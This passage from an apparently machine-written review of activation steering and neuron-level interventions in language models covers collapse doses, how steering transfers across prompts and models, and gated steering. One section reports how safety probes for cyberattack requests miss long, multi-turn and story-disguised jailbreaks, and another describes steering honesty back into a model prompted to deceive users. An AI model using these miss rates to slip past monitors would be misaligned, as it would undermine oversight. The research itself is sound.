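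Gemma-3 collapses at about a fifth of the usual push because nearly all of its stream's length lies in one coordinate. That coordinate inflates the budget, but the rest of the stream, which holds most of the information about the text, is much shorter. Under the usual formula for the participation ratio, a value of 1.1 means the other coordinates together have about 22% of the total length. A push of 0.31 budgets is 1.4 times as long as this remainder, which is close to the multiple of the budget at which the other models collapse. Because the participation ratio is rounded, the true multiple could be from 1.2 to 2.0, but the calculation suggests that Gemma's stream is less unusual than it appears in the table.

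The ratio doesn't predict the smaller differences between models. Phi has the second-lowest ratio but withstands a push of 1.38 budgets. Across all eight models, the correlation between the ratio and the collapse point isn't statistically significant.

Counting word pairs catches repetition but misses fluent text that has wandered off topic, so quality may suffer long before the text counts as collapsed. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model's prose between calm and stormy styles, with pushes of 5% to 50% of the stream's length. A language model judged the text less coherent toward the upper end of that range. The paper used whole steering vectors instead of single neurons, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. Still, its strongest push was only about a third of what it takes to collapse most of Liu's models.

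A mathematical analysis helps to explain why steering works up to a point and then fails. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study a simplified language model with a difference-of-averages steering vector. In their model, a dose $c$ changes the probability of token $z$ to

$$p_c(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{c\,M(z)}.$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in texts with the desired quality, minus its average in the contrasting texts. Suppose three tokens have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At a dose of 2.5, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.45 and 0.28, so any of the three could plausibly be sampled. At a dose of 6, the third token has a probability of 0.95. As the dose rises, most tokens in this model become more likely and then less likely, as the second token does here, while the token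 with the highest $M$ eventually gets nearly all the probability.

A model that keeps choosing from a few such tokens will repeat itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same general pattern in experiments on eleven language models. They also show that the dose at which each token peaks varies with context, which is a reason to let a gate adjust the dose instead of fixing it for every prompt.

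### Predicting the two points in advance

Liu's main test used 15 further neurons in five models. Before pushing all but one of them, Liu wrote down where the text should collapse. Liu based each prediction on the model's weights, the length of its stream on ordinary text, and the collapse points already measured in that model family, with an adjustment for depth. The average error was 0.14 in alignment overall and about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

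A much simpler rule, which always predicts 0.30 for Gemma and 0.83 (1.5 budgets) for every other model, also has an average error of 0.14, and only 0.05 in the first 80% of the layers. So adjusting for depth didn't help on these neurons. The simpler rule still needs the budget to convert an alignment into an actual push.

The errors also look smaller when measured in alignment than in dose. Around an alignment of 0.83, an error of 0.07 in either direction corresponds to doses from 1.2 to 2.1 budgets, so staying safely below the collapse point would require a wide margin.

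Predicting whether a neuron would have a usable range at all was harder. Liu's predictions were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, compared with 10 for guessing "yes" every time and 12 for guessing "no" for Gemma and "yes" for everything else. Liu's account deserves some credit for the Gemma rule, because Liu's measurements show that Gemma is different. But outside Gemma, it missed all three neurons that had no usable range.

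These neurons failed for several reasons:

- **The text collapses first.** In Gemma-3, text collapses at an alignment of about 0.30 even when the experimenter adds the push directly to the stream. The language neuron in Qwen3-4B needed slightly more than that to flip.
- **The neuron can't push hard enough.** Because Gemma-3 normalises the MLP's output, the alignment never exceeded 0.19 when Liu set the activations of four neurons as high as 80 and as low as −80. This need not apply to every Gemma model, since the investment dial worked on Gemma-4-12B.
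- **The neuron is too close to the output.** Two neurons near the end of Qwen models had no effect at any dose that left the text readable. Liu's explanation is that too few layers remained to turn the change into different behaviour.

The remaining failure outside Gemma was a borderline case, in which a weak effect fell just short of Liu's standard.

Liu's rules make the account hard to refute. If a neuron never responds, Liu classifies it as too close to the output rather than counting it as a failed prediction. Another neuron appeared to break the condition, because the behaviour flipped at 0.67 but the text had already collapsed at 0.57. Liu then found that the collapse figure came from pushing the neuron in the opposite direction, where the behaviour didn't change. In the direction that did change the behaviour, the flip came at about 0.40 and the collapse at 0.85 or higher. The correction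 is reasonable, but Liu made it after seeing the result.

The flip point is the less predictable of the two. Liu predicted 0.45 for almost every neuron, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. An attempt to predict the flip from a neuron's response to small pushes also failed, because random neurons from the same layers responded about as strongly.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest push that would change a behaviour by ten percentage points, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need smaller pushes, perhaps because pushing one also moves its neighbours. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.266 in Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring this closeness helps to rank features but not to choose a dose, because it explained almost none of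 the variation in the size of the push needed. The study tried only eight doses, which may be part of the reason.

Liu's single-author preprint studies neurons chosen to develop and test the idea. All 15 neurons in the prediction test came from the work on refusals, so the test didn't cover the language and arithmetic neurons. No other group appears to have repeated the measurements.

### Why gradients can miss a controlling neuron

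A gradient measures the effect of a tiny push, which may say little about a large one. Let $M$ be the lead of the desired output over the usual one, measured in logits, and let $x$ be the alignment. For small pushes,

$$M(x) \approx M_0 + \alpha x + \tfrac12\beta x^2.$$

A gradient search ranks neurons by the size of $\alpha$, so a neuron with $M_0 = -2$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 50$ gets a score of zero, even though the output flips at an alignment of 0.28. Liu argues that many controlling neurons are like this. Their output vectors don't point directly toward the desired output, and the effect appears only after later layers amplify the change.

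The formula is only an illustration, because it predicts flip points badly. For several neurons that flipped at alignments of 0.4 to 0.6, it gave values of 1.0 to 1.4, though alignment cannot exceed 1. But both harmless examples fit the general argument. The language neuron's gradient was in the bottom few per cent, and the arithmetic neuron came last in a group of 61.

Liu instead finds candidates with a contrastive search, which runs the model on two sets of prompts and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, this search, with a filter for neurons likely to cause collapse, recovered all four neurons already known to control a behaviour. The top 20 neurons by gradient included none of them. The comparison favours the contrastive search because the four neurons were originally found with that kind of search. It also produces false leads,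 and in one search the highest-ranked neuron had no usable range.

Liu's other argument against gradients is that they favour neurons with long output vectors, which have small budgets and so make the text collapse at smaller values of $t$. This argument is less convincing because, by Liu's own account, a small budget also makes the behaviour flip at a smaller $t$, so the usable range stays the same when measured in budgets. Long output vectors are a problem mainly when experimenters give every neuron the same fixed push.

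An earlier paper, *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), scores each neuron by multiplying its change in activation between two prompts by how directly its output vector affects the logits in question. On Qwen3-4B, removing the ten highest-scoring neurons reduced the difference in logits by 56.2%, compared with 40.7% for the best of three gradient methods, but on Llama the gradient methods did better. The investment study also started from gradients to find its neurons. Gradient methods therefore miss some controlling neurons but not all, and the better search method seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

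### When zero doesn't switch a neuron off

Researchers often test a neuron by setting its activation to zero, rather than pushing it, and seeing what goes wrong. This can be misleading if the neuron is normally close to zero in the texts where it matters.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a group of 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen because their activations in English text overlap little with their activations in six other languages. Their activations average 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages, and 70% of the neurons have a negative average in English. "Activation" here means only the Swish factor of the neuron's formula, but setting that to zero also makes the neuron's output zero.

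Setting all 188 neurons to zero increased the model's loss on English text by only 0.011. Replacing their activations with the averages from the other languages increased it by 1.466, cutting the typical probability of the correct next token to less than a quarter of its former value. These neurons are normally close to zero on English text, so testing only zero would have made them seem unimportant for English.

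Replacing the neurons' values with an average from other languages is closer to steering than to switching the neurons off, because it moves them to values that normally accompany French or Japanese. The damage shows that these values can disrupt English, but not that the neurons help produce it.

The researchers also tested whether any shift of this size would do the same damage. They took equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart. The loss rose by an average of 0.013 over the seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters. But the control doesn't match the lengths of the vectors added to the stream, so the selected neurons may have received larger pushes in Liu's sense.

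The English neurons with negative averages were especially useful for switching the model out of English. The researchers set English neurons to their non-English averages and the new language's neurons to their usual values in that language. The output was in the intended language 75% of the time when they changed the English neurons with negative averages, and 15% of the time when they changed those with positive averages. Changing only as many negative neurons as there were positive ones worked just as well as changing all the negative ones.

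This method sets many neurons to values that occur in ordinary text, while steering with Liu's language neuron required adding a vector about a third as long as the residual stream vector.

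## Do small interventions work on other prompts?

A neuron and a dose that work on the prompts used to choose them may fail on others. Papers often call any success on fresh prompts generalisation, but this can refer to four different tests. Suppose a push makes a model answer customers' emails more formally. Researchers can test it on new emails, on reworded or translated versions of the original emails, on emails placed late in a long conversation, or on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic problems, where it should change nothing. Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that the push would pass the others.

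Most of the evidence comes from steering vectors built from many examples. It is also relevant to single neurons, because adding a constant to an MLP neuron's activation adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The held-out tests of the investment and social-distance dials mostly used new prompts of the same kind.

### New prompts of the same kind

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how steering varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, and built a steering vector for each set from a difference of averages. They then applied seven doses, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and measured how much the logit of the desired answer exceeded that of the other answer. A question's "steerability" is the slope of this difference against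 the dose. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the desired answer.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes. For several behaviours, nearly half of the questions did.

An average effect can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the desired answer starts 0.5 logits behind a competing answer on each of ten questions. One vector moves it up by 3 logits relative to the competing answer on six questions and down by 2 on the other four, for an average gain of (18 − 8)/10 = 1. Another vector moves it up by 1 on every question. Both have the same average effect, but the first vector produces the desired answer on six questions and the second on all ten.

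Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" were the desired answer equally often, but some vectors still worked better when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" made a similar difference.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven helped on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, found that steering had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the behaviour.

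Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. Each example gives a difference between two hidden states, one with the behaviour and one without. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states overlapped little along the steering vector. The more similar the directions, the better the average difference represents each example. If there are many differences of equal length and the cosine between any two is $c$, the cosine between each one and their average is about $\sqrt{c}$. This is 0.71 when $c = 0.5$ but only 0.22 when $c = 0.05$, so in the second case the average is a poor guide to any single example. Checking both properties before steering takes very little compute because it needs only the training data.

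*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by type. In the most common type, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the family of concepts being steered, the prompt's hidden state points away from the steering vector. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. The state may instead start farther from the target and need a larger push. Eshraghi and colleagues tested gates designed to pick tokens that were poorly aligned with the vector, and steering those tokens worked better than steering at random.

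The variation also appears outside multiple-choice questions. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million steered replies across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, answered the prompt and showed the concept. Between 11% and 23% succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include doses that were far too weak or too strong, but the success rate stayed low across the whole range. Which doses worked, and how widely they ranged, varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

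This suggests choosing the dose separately for each prompt. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a reply's first six tokens whether it would be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. The classifier compares the model's hidden states on those tokens with and without steering. On concepts absent from its training, it reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. That is accurate enough to greatly reduce the computation needed to find a good dose, since most attempts can stop after a few tokens. The classifier is more elaborate than a logistic unit that reads one hidden state.

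### Rewordings and other languages

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the text around each question, encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the instructions were usually easy to steer with them (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B), but steering was weaker on average. It also tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although this correlation was weak. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

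*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed dose for each method while changing the prompts. In a test on hallucination, a difference-of-averages vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.67 with an added role prompt and to 0.72 with a new template. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering had raised the score only from 0.46 to 0.52, and neither change lowered it. The prompt comparisons are all between steered models, so part of the fall on Llama may be an effect of the role prompt that would occur without steering too.

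Tests in other languages show why steering should be checked for more than its intended effect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose each method's dose on English prompts, then tested the method at that dose in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the concept, how relevant they were to the request and how fluent they were. The table gives changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the share of the English improvement in a combined score that remained in the other languages.

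| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Gated steering, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Gated steering, one layer | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 82% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

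The difference-of-averages vector added the concept just as strongly in the other languages, but it damaged relevance more than twice as much. A test that checked only for the concept would have shown perfect transfer. Relevance suffered more in the other languages for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency suffered more for 9.

### Steering against a written prompt

The written prompt in the table is a serious competitor to steering, because anyone can try it without access to the model's hidden states. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting beat every steering method tested, and fine-tuning came second. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result by showing that features from sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark if they are selected and labeled more carefully.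 This makes the features more competitive but doesn't show that they beat prompting.

The gated methods in the table come from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which trains the steering to imitate what a written prompt does to the hidden states. A gate varies the strength of the steering from token to token. When applied at all layers, the method closely reproduces the prompt's effect. Methods that steer at a single layer don't, and at that layer they leave the hidden state farther from its prompted value than no steering would, although the gap narrows in later layers.

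The all-layer version added more of the concept than the written prompt did, but it reduced relevance four times as much in English. Across 23 methods and two sizes of Gemma, Yang and colleagues found no way of steering hidden states that added more of the concept than the prompt without causing more side effects overall. This result depends on having a good prompt. They had a language model write one for each concept, which reduced relevance by 0.11 points, compared with 0.30 for a fixed instruction with the concept filled in.

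In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched prompting on broad targets, such as a general personality trait or sentiment, but fell behind as the targets became more specific. Prompting scored about the same at every level of detail.

Prompting is less useful when the prompt itself causes the bad behavior. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to deceive users about its own mistakes. Steering restored much of the model's honesty while the malicious instruction stayed in place.

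### Neurons tied to one question

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests small groups of MLP neurons, instead of whole steering vectors, in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, Yavuz sets 12 neurons to zero, to their average values on other prompts, to their values on one other prompt, or to their values on a prompt chosen to suggest a particular answer. The last method is called patching.

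Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. Zeroing the same chosen neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. These neurons don't seem to store or retrieve capitals, because replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations barely differed between questions, so the neurons evidently supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, perhaps connected with the format, and this is why zeroing them also affects new questions.

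The other three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, answered questions that take two steps. For example, answering who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* requires getting from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. Across the three models, this made the intermediate answer ("Simba") more likely than the correct one ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

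Yavuz then tested every possible subset of each group. A single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 cases, while another needed at least eight. In 17 cases, two sets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, existing in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more, though Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. A neuron that switches an answer may therefore be one of several that could do so.

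When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets of neurons kept almost the same order of strength, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. This doesn't prove that the answer still switched, because the order can stay the same even if all the effects shrink. On other two-step questions, the same neurons had little effect, even when patched with values suited to the new question. Switching the answer requires reducing the correct answer's lead by more than 100%. The typical reduction was 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the question used to find the neurons.

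Part of the effect on the original question was plain disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the lead by 85% to 92%, about half as much as the matching values did. Patches are also gentler than the dials, which push a neuron at every token and often well beyond its usual range. A dial could therefore affect more prompts than a patch does, but its transfer would still need testing on questions with different content.

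### Long answers and conversations

The effects of steering at every token can build up. When a transformer processes a token, it stores keys and values, the numbers it later uses to look up earlier text. If steering changes these numbers, the model retrieves already steered information for each new token and is then steered again. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids this by changing the stored numbers only once, after the model has read the prompt.

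*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested steering on Qwen3-8B over 20 turns with five concepts, using a dose chosen on the first turn. With a difference-of-averages vector, the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model began repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, though the replies stayed fluent. With the paper's own method, which steers along several directions at once, it fell only from 93% to 80%.

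Steering can also weaken during a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) trains its steering on single replies. Over turns 2 to 10, its score was 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately, and by turn 10 the score had dropped to 0.75. When half of the training requests included earlier turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

Steering fewer tokens seems to help with the build-up. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in an answer, to stop a reasoning model from doubting its own work. It removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph, and the text became less repetitive as it went on. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, had no such effect. The method needs no learned gate because position alone determines where the vector is added.

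Herbster and colleagues use a gate that depends on content. They train a logistic classifier on hidden states from honest and dishonest replies, then steer only the tokens it classifies as dishonest. In conversations of five or ten turns, constant steering made the model repeat itself within and between replies. The gated versions caused much less repetition and kept the intended trait. However, the gated versions also vary the steering strength from token to token, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement.

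### Prompts on which nothing should change

A constant push also affects requests unrelated to its purpose. Ding and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the vector is built. On their Llama models, difference-of-averages vectors often left scores on general knowledge and reading tests almost unchanged, while vectors from principal component analysis lowered them more consistently. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the strength of the push. Some weak pushes improved unrelated scores, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the direction, so the improvement came from the direction itself and not from slightly disturbing the model.

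Gates should be most useful on other prompts, because a closed gate leaves the model unchanged. Herbster and colleagues' gated methods preserved general ability better than constant steering, although one still lowered it when steering Llama toward honesty. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding made models refuse harmless requests more often, even with its gate. Whether a gate stays closed when it should depends on how reliable its signal is on unfamiliar text.

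### Linear probes on unfamiliar text

A logistic unit that reads a hidden state is called a linear probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

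| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
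| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

The methods in the first two rows train a linear probe the same way and differ only in how they combine its scores. Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Suppose each token of a 500-token harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a 1,000-token prompt but −0.99 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for entirely harmless text.

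Taking the highest point of a moving average avoids the dilution, but a longer text gives the average more chances to cross the threshold by accident. This probe halves its running total at each token, just like the leaky neuron in the worked run with $\tau = 2$. It flags a prompt if the average ever crosses the threshold, which is the same as asking whether such a neuron would fire at least once. The signal is different from the disagreement between two models, so the 75% rate of false alarms doesn't carry over to Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding. It does show that a leaky total can miss few attacks and still be unusable on harmless conversations. (The rates in that column are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably had only 61 conversations.)

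Training on long prompts almost eliminated the problem for the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The probe that combines attention with short windows did nearly as well on long prompts without being trained on any. Even with multi-turn conversations in the training data, both probes missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The windowed probe missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend passing uncertain cases to a full language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone.

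A steering gate may have a harder task than these probes, which classify a whole prompt. The gate has to classify single tokens while the model writes, often from hidden states that the steering has already changed. Still, Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering, built from 50 role-play scenarios, also reduced deception in a multi-agent game and restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had corrupted. The steering and gate therefore worked together in new settings, but these results don't show how often the gate opened correctly.

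### How rare false firings add up

A per-token gate makes hundreds of decisions in one answer, so even a low error rate can matter. Call it a false firing when the gate opens on a token that needs no guidance. If false firings are independent and have probability $p$ at each token, the chance of at least one in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$, 99.3% of harmless 500-token answers would contain a false firing. With $p = 0.1\%$, 39% would. To keep the share of affected answers down to 1%, $p$ would have to be about 0.002%.

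In practice, false firings aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so whatever causes a false firing at one token is usually still there at the next. Some harmless prompts, such as questions about computer security, also resemble the gate's target throughout. And once a firing has changed the text, the new text may keep the gate open. Suppose 5% of answers have false firings at 20% of their tokens and the rest have none. The overall rate is still 1% per token, but only 5% of answers are affected, each with about 100 false firings. A developer therefore can't work out how many answers will be affected from the per-token error rate alone, and has to run the gate on complete harmless answers and count those with false firings.

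Accumulating the signal over several tokens removes isolated errors. The table compares a gate that opens after a single signal with one that opens only after two in a row. It shows the share of 500-token answers in which each gate opens falsely, at an average of one false signal per 100 tokens. In the clustered case, each false signal has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

| False signals | One signal opens the gate | Two in a row open the gate |
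|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 5% |
| Clustered | 92% | 72% |

Waiting for a second signal almost solves the problem if the errors are independent, but helps much less if they cluster. It also delays the response to a real danger by a token.

Accumulation can't correct a persistent error. For instance, if a small expert differs from the target in style, their disagreement might stay at 0.6 throughout a harmless answer. With $\tau = 2$ and a threshold of 1, the neuron's total would go from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so it would fire at every third token. Accumulation causes these false firings, because a single disagreement of 0.6 wouldn't reach the threshold. The harm they do depends mainly on the guidance strength that the prompt rating sets.

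## Do small interventions work in other model sizes and families?

A steering result from one model can carry over to another in three ways. The same search method may find a neuron, vector or gate with a similar effect in the second model. The original neuron or gate may itself work in the second model. Or the effect may grow or shrink predictably with model size, so that tests on small models predict what happens in large ones. The investment dial is evidence only of the first, because it worked on five models but each needed its own neuron and dose.

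### What can move between models

A neuron's index is an arbitrary label. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their input and output vectors, doesn't change the function the model computes, because the layer only sums their contributions. The role each neuron takes on depends partly on the random initial weights. Neuron 4099 in layer 23 of Qwen3-8B therefore has no special relation to neuron 4099 in a Llama model.

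Neurons at the same index can keep some of their function when one model is a further-trained version of the other. *CRANE* (2026) identified sets of neurons that matter for a particular language in the base version of Llama-2-7B, then intervened on the same indices in the chat version. This still damaged the chat model's performance in the intended language in several cases, most clearly Vietnamese, but the paper describes the neurons' influence as only partly preserved.

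A gate that reads the hidden state is also specific to its model, because another model's hidden state may have a different length or arrange its information differently. The leaky neuron in Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding can run with any pair of models that share a vocabulary, but a threshold chosen for one pair may not suit another.

Likewise, an expert can be reused only with target models that share its vocabulary, since token number 500 could be a common English word in one vocabulary and part of a Chinese word in another. Matching tokens by spelling doesn't fully solve this, because one model may split a word that the other keeps whole.

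### Neurons that recur

If separately trained models developed the same neurons, researchers could recognise a neuron in a new model by when it activates, whatever its index. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating each layer's activations, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

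Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed (about 1.3%). The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,530 passed, not far from the number in the medium model. Perhaps a roughly fixed set of neuron functions recurs, and larger models add neurons whose functions don't. Two sizes are too few to tell, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

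Most of the recurring neurons had simple functions. Some responded to a single word or letter, and others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. Some neurons near the end of the model made a group of tokens, such as years, more or less likely. Setting one neuron to a high value made the model less certain about the next token but barely changed the order of the candidates. None of the main groups resembles a switch for refusing requests or for buying shares.

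*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. The share depends heavily on the cut-off: at 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

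Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that deleting about 94% of the neurons has almost no effect, which is hard to believe, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

In both studies, the models differed only in their random starting weights, which makes the same neurons more likely to recur. Models from different families also differ in design and training data, so they probably share fewer neurons.

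### Translating a direction

A steering vector can move to another model if someone translates it first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out the method. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and fit a linear map that predicts one hidden state from the other, $h_B \approx M h_A + o$. If a push changes $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the predicted change in model B is

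$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+o\big) - \big(M h_A + o\big) = M\delta,$$

so $M\delta$ is the translated steering vector.

A gate that reads the hidden state needs a map in the other direction, $h_A \approx N h_B + o'$. Putting this into the gate's weighted sum gives

$$\theta\cdot h_A \approx (N^\top\theta)\cdot h_B + \theta\cdot o'.$$

The translated gate has weights $N^\top\theta$ and an added constant, so in principle both a steering vector and its gate can transfer to a new model.

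Steering vectors translated from one model to another work unevenly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) translated vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B that change the language of a reply. For some languages the translated vector worked about as well as one built in the larger model, for others it did almost nothing, and few fell in between.

*VERS* covers a much wider range of sizes. It takes a direction that reduces self-doubt from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and translates it for larger Qwen3 models. The translated direction reduced doubt and shortened answers in every larger model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, but each model needed its own fitted map and steering strength. All the models came from one family and shared a tokenizer, which makes it easy to line up their hidden states token by token. *Linear Representation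 Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moves vectors only from smaller to larger models in the same family.

Translation doesn't require models to have matching neurons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that models agree approximately up to a rotation. A rotation mixes coordinates, so one neuron's translated output vector may correspond to a combination of many neurons in the second model. The translation therefore produces a steering vector, and the second model may have no single neuron with the same effect.

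### The same method on many models

Repeating a method from scratch in a new model avoids the need for translation, but the method may still fail. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies used only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt gives several pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", before asking for the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and a task vector is the hidden state from a single such prompt. The researchers put either vector into the model while it answers a prompt with no examples. If the vector captures the task, the model should do about as well as it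 does with five examples.

The table shows how often the vectors reached a given share of the five-example score, across all combinations of model and task.

| Method | Half the score | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

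Da Silva and colleagues tested the function vectors in the second row generously, trying every layer, eight different numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, then counting the best result for each model and task. Almost half of the model-task pairs still fell short of 90%.

The third method, DoLa, compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to make answers more truthful. The original study tested it only on first-generation Llama models. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.41 to 0.52. It raised the score of the Llama-2 model of the same size only from 0.43 to 0.44, and lowered Qwen2-72B's from 0.63 to 0.46.

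The researchers found nothing in the models' design that explained these differences. Some models may spread a task over more components than others. For example, the function vector for naming capitals didn't work in Mistral-7B until it combined 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's total. None of the three methods steers with a single neuron, but finding one that controls a behaviour would be difficult for the same reason in a model that spreads that behaviour widely.

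More recent results are better but still vary. Yavuz patched 12 neurons, chosen separately for each model and question, in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In each model, this switched the answers to six of the seven two-step questions that all three shared.

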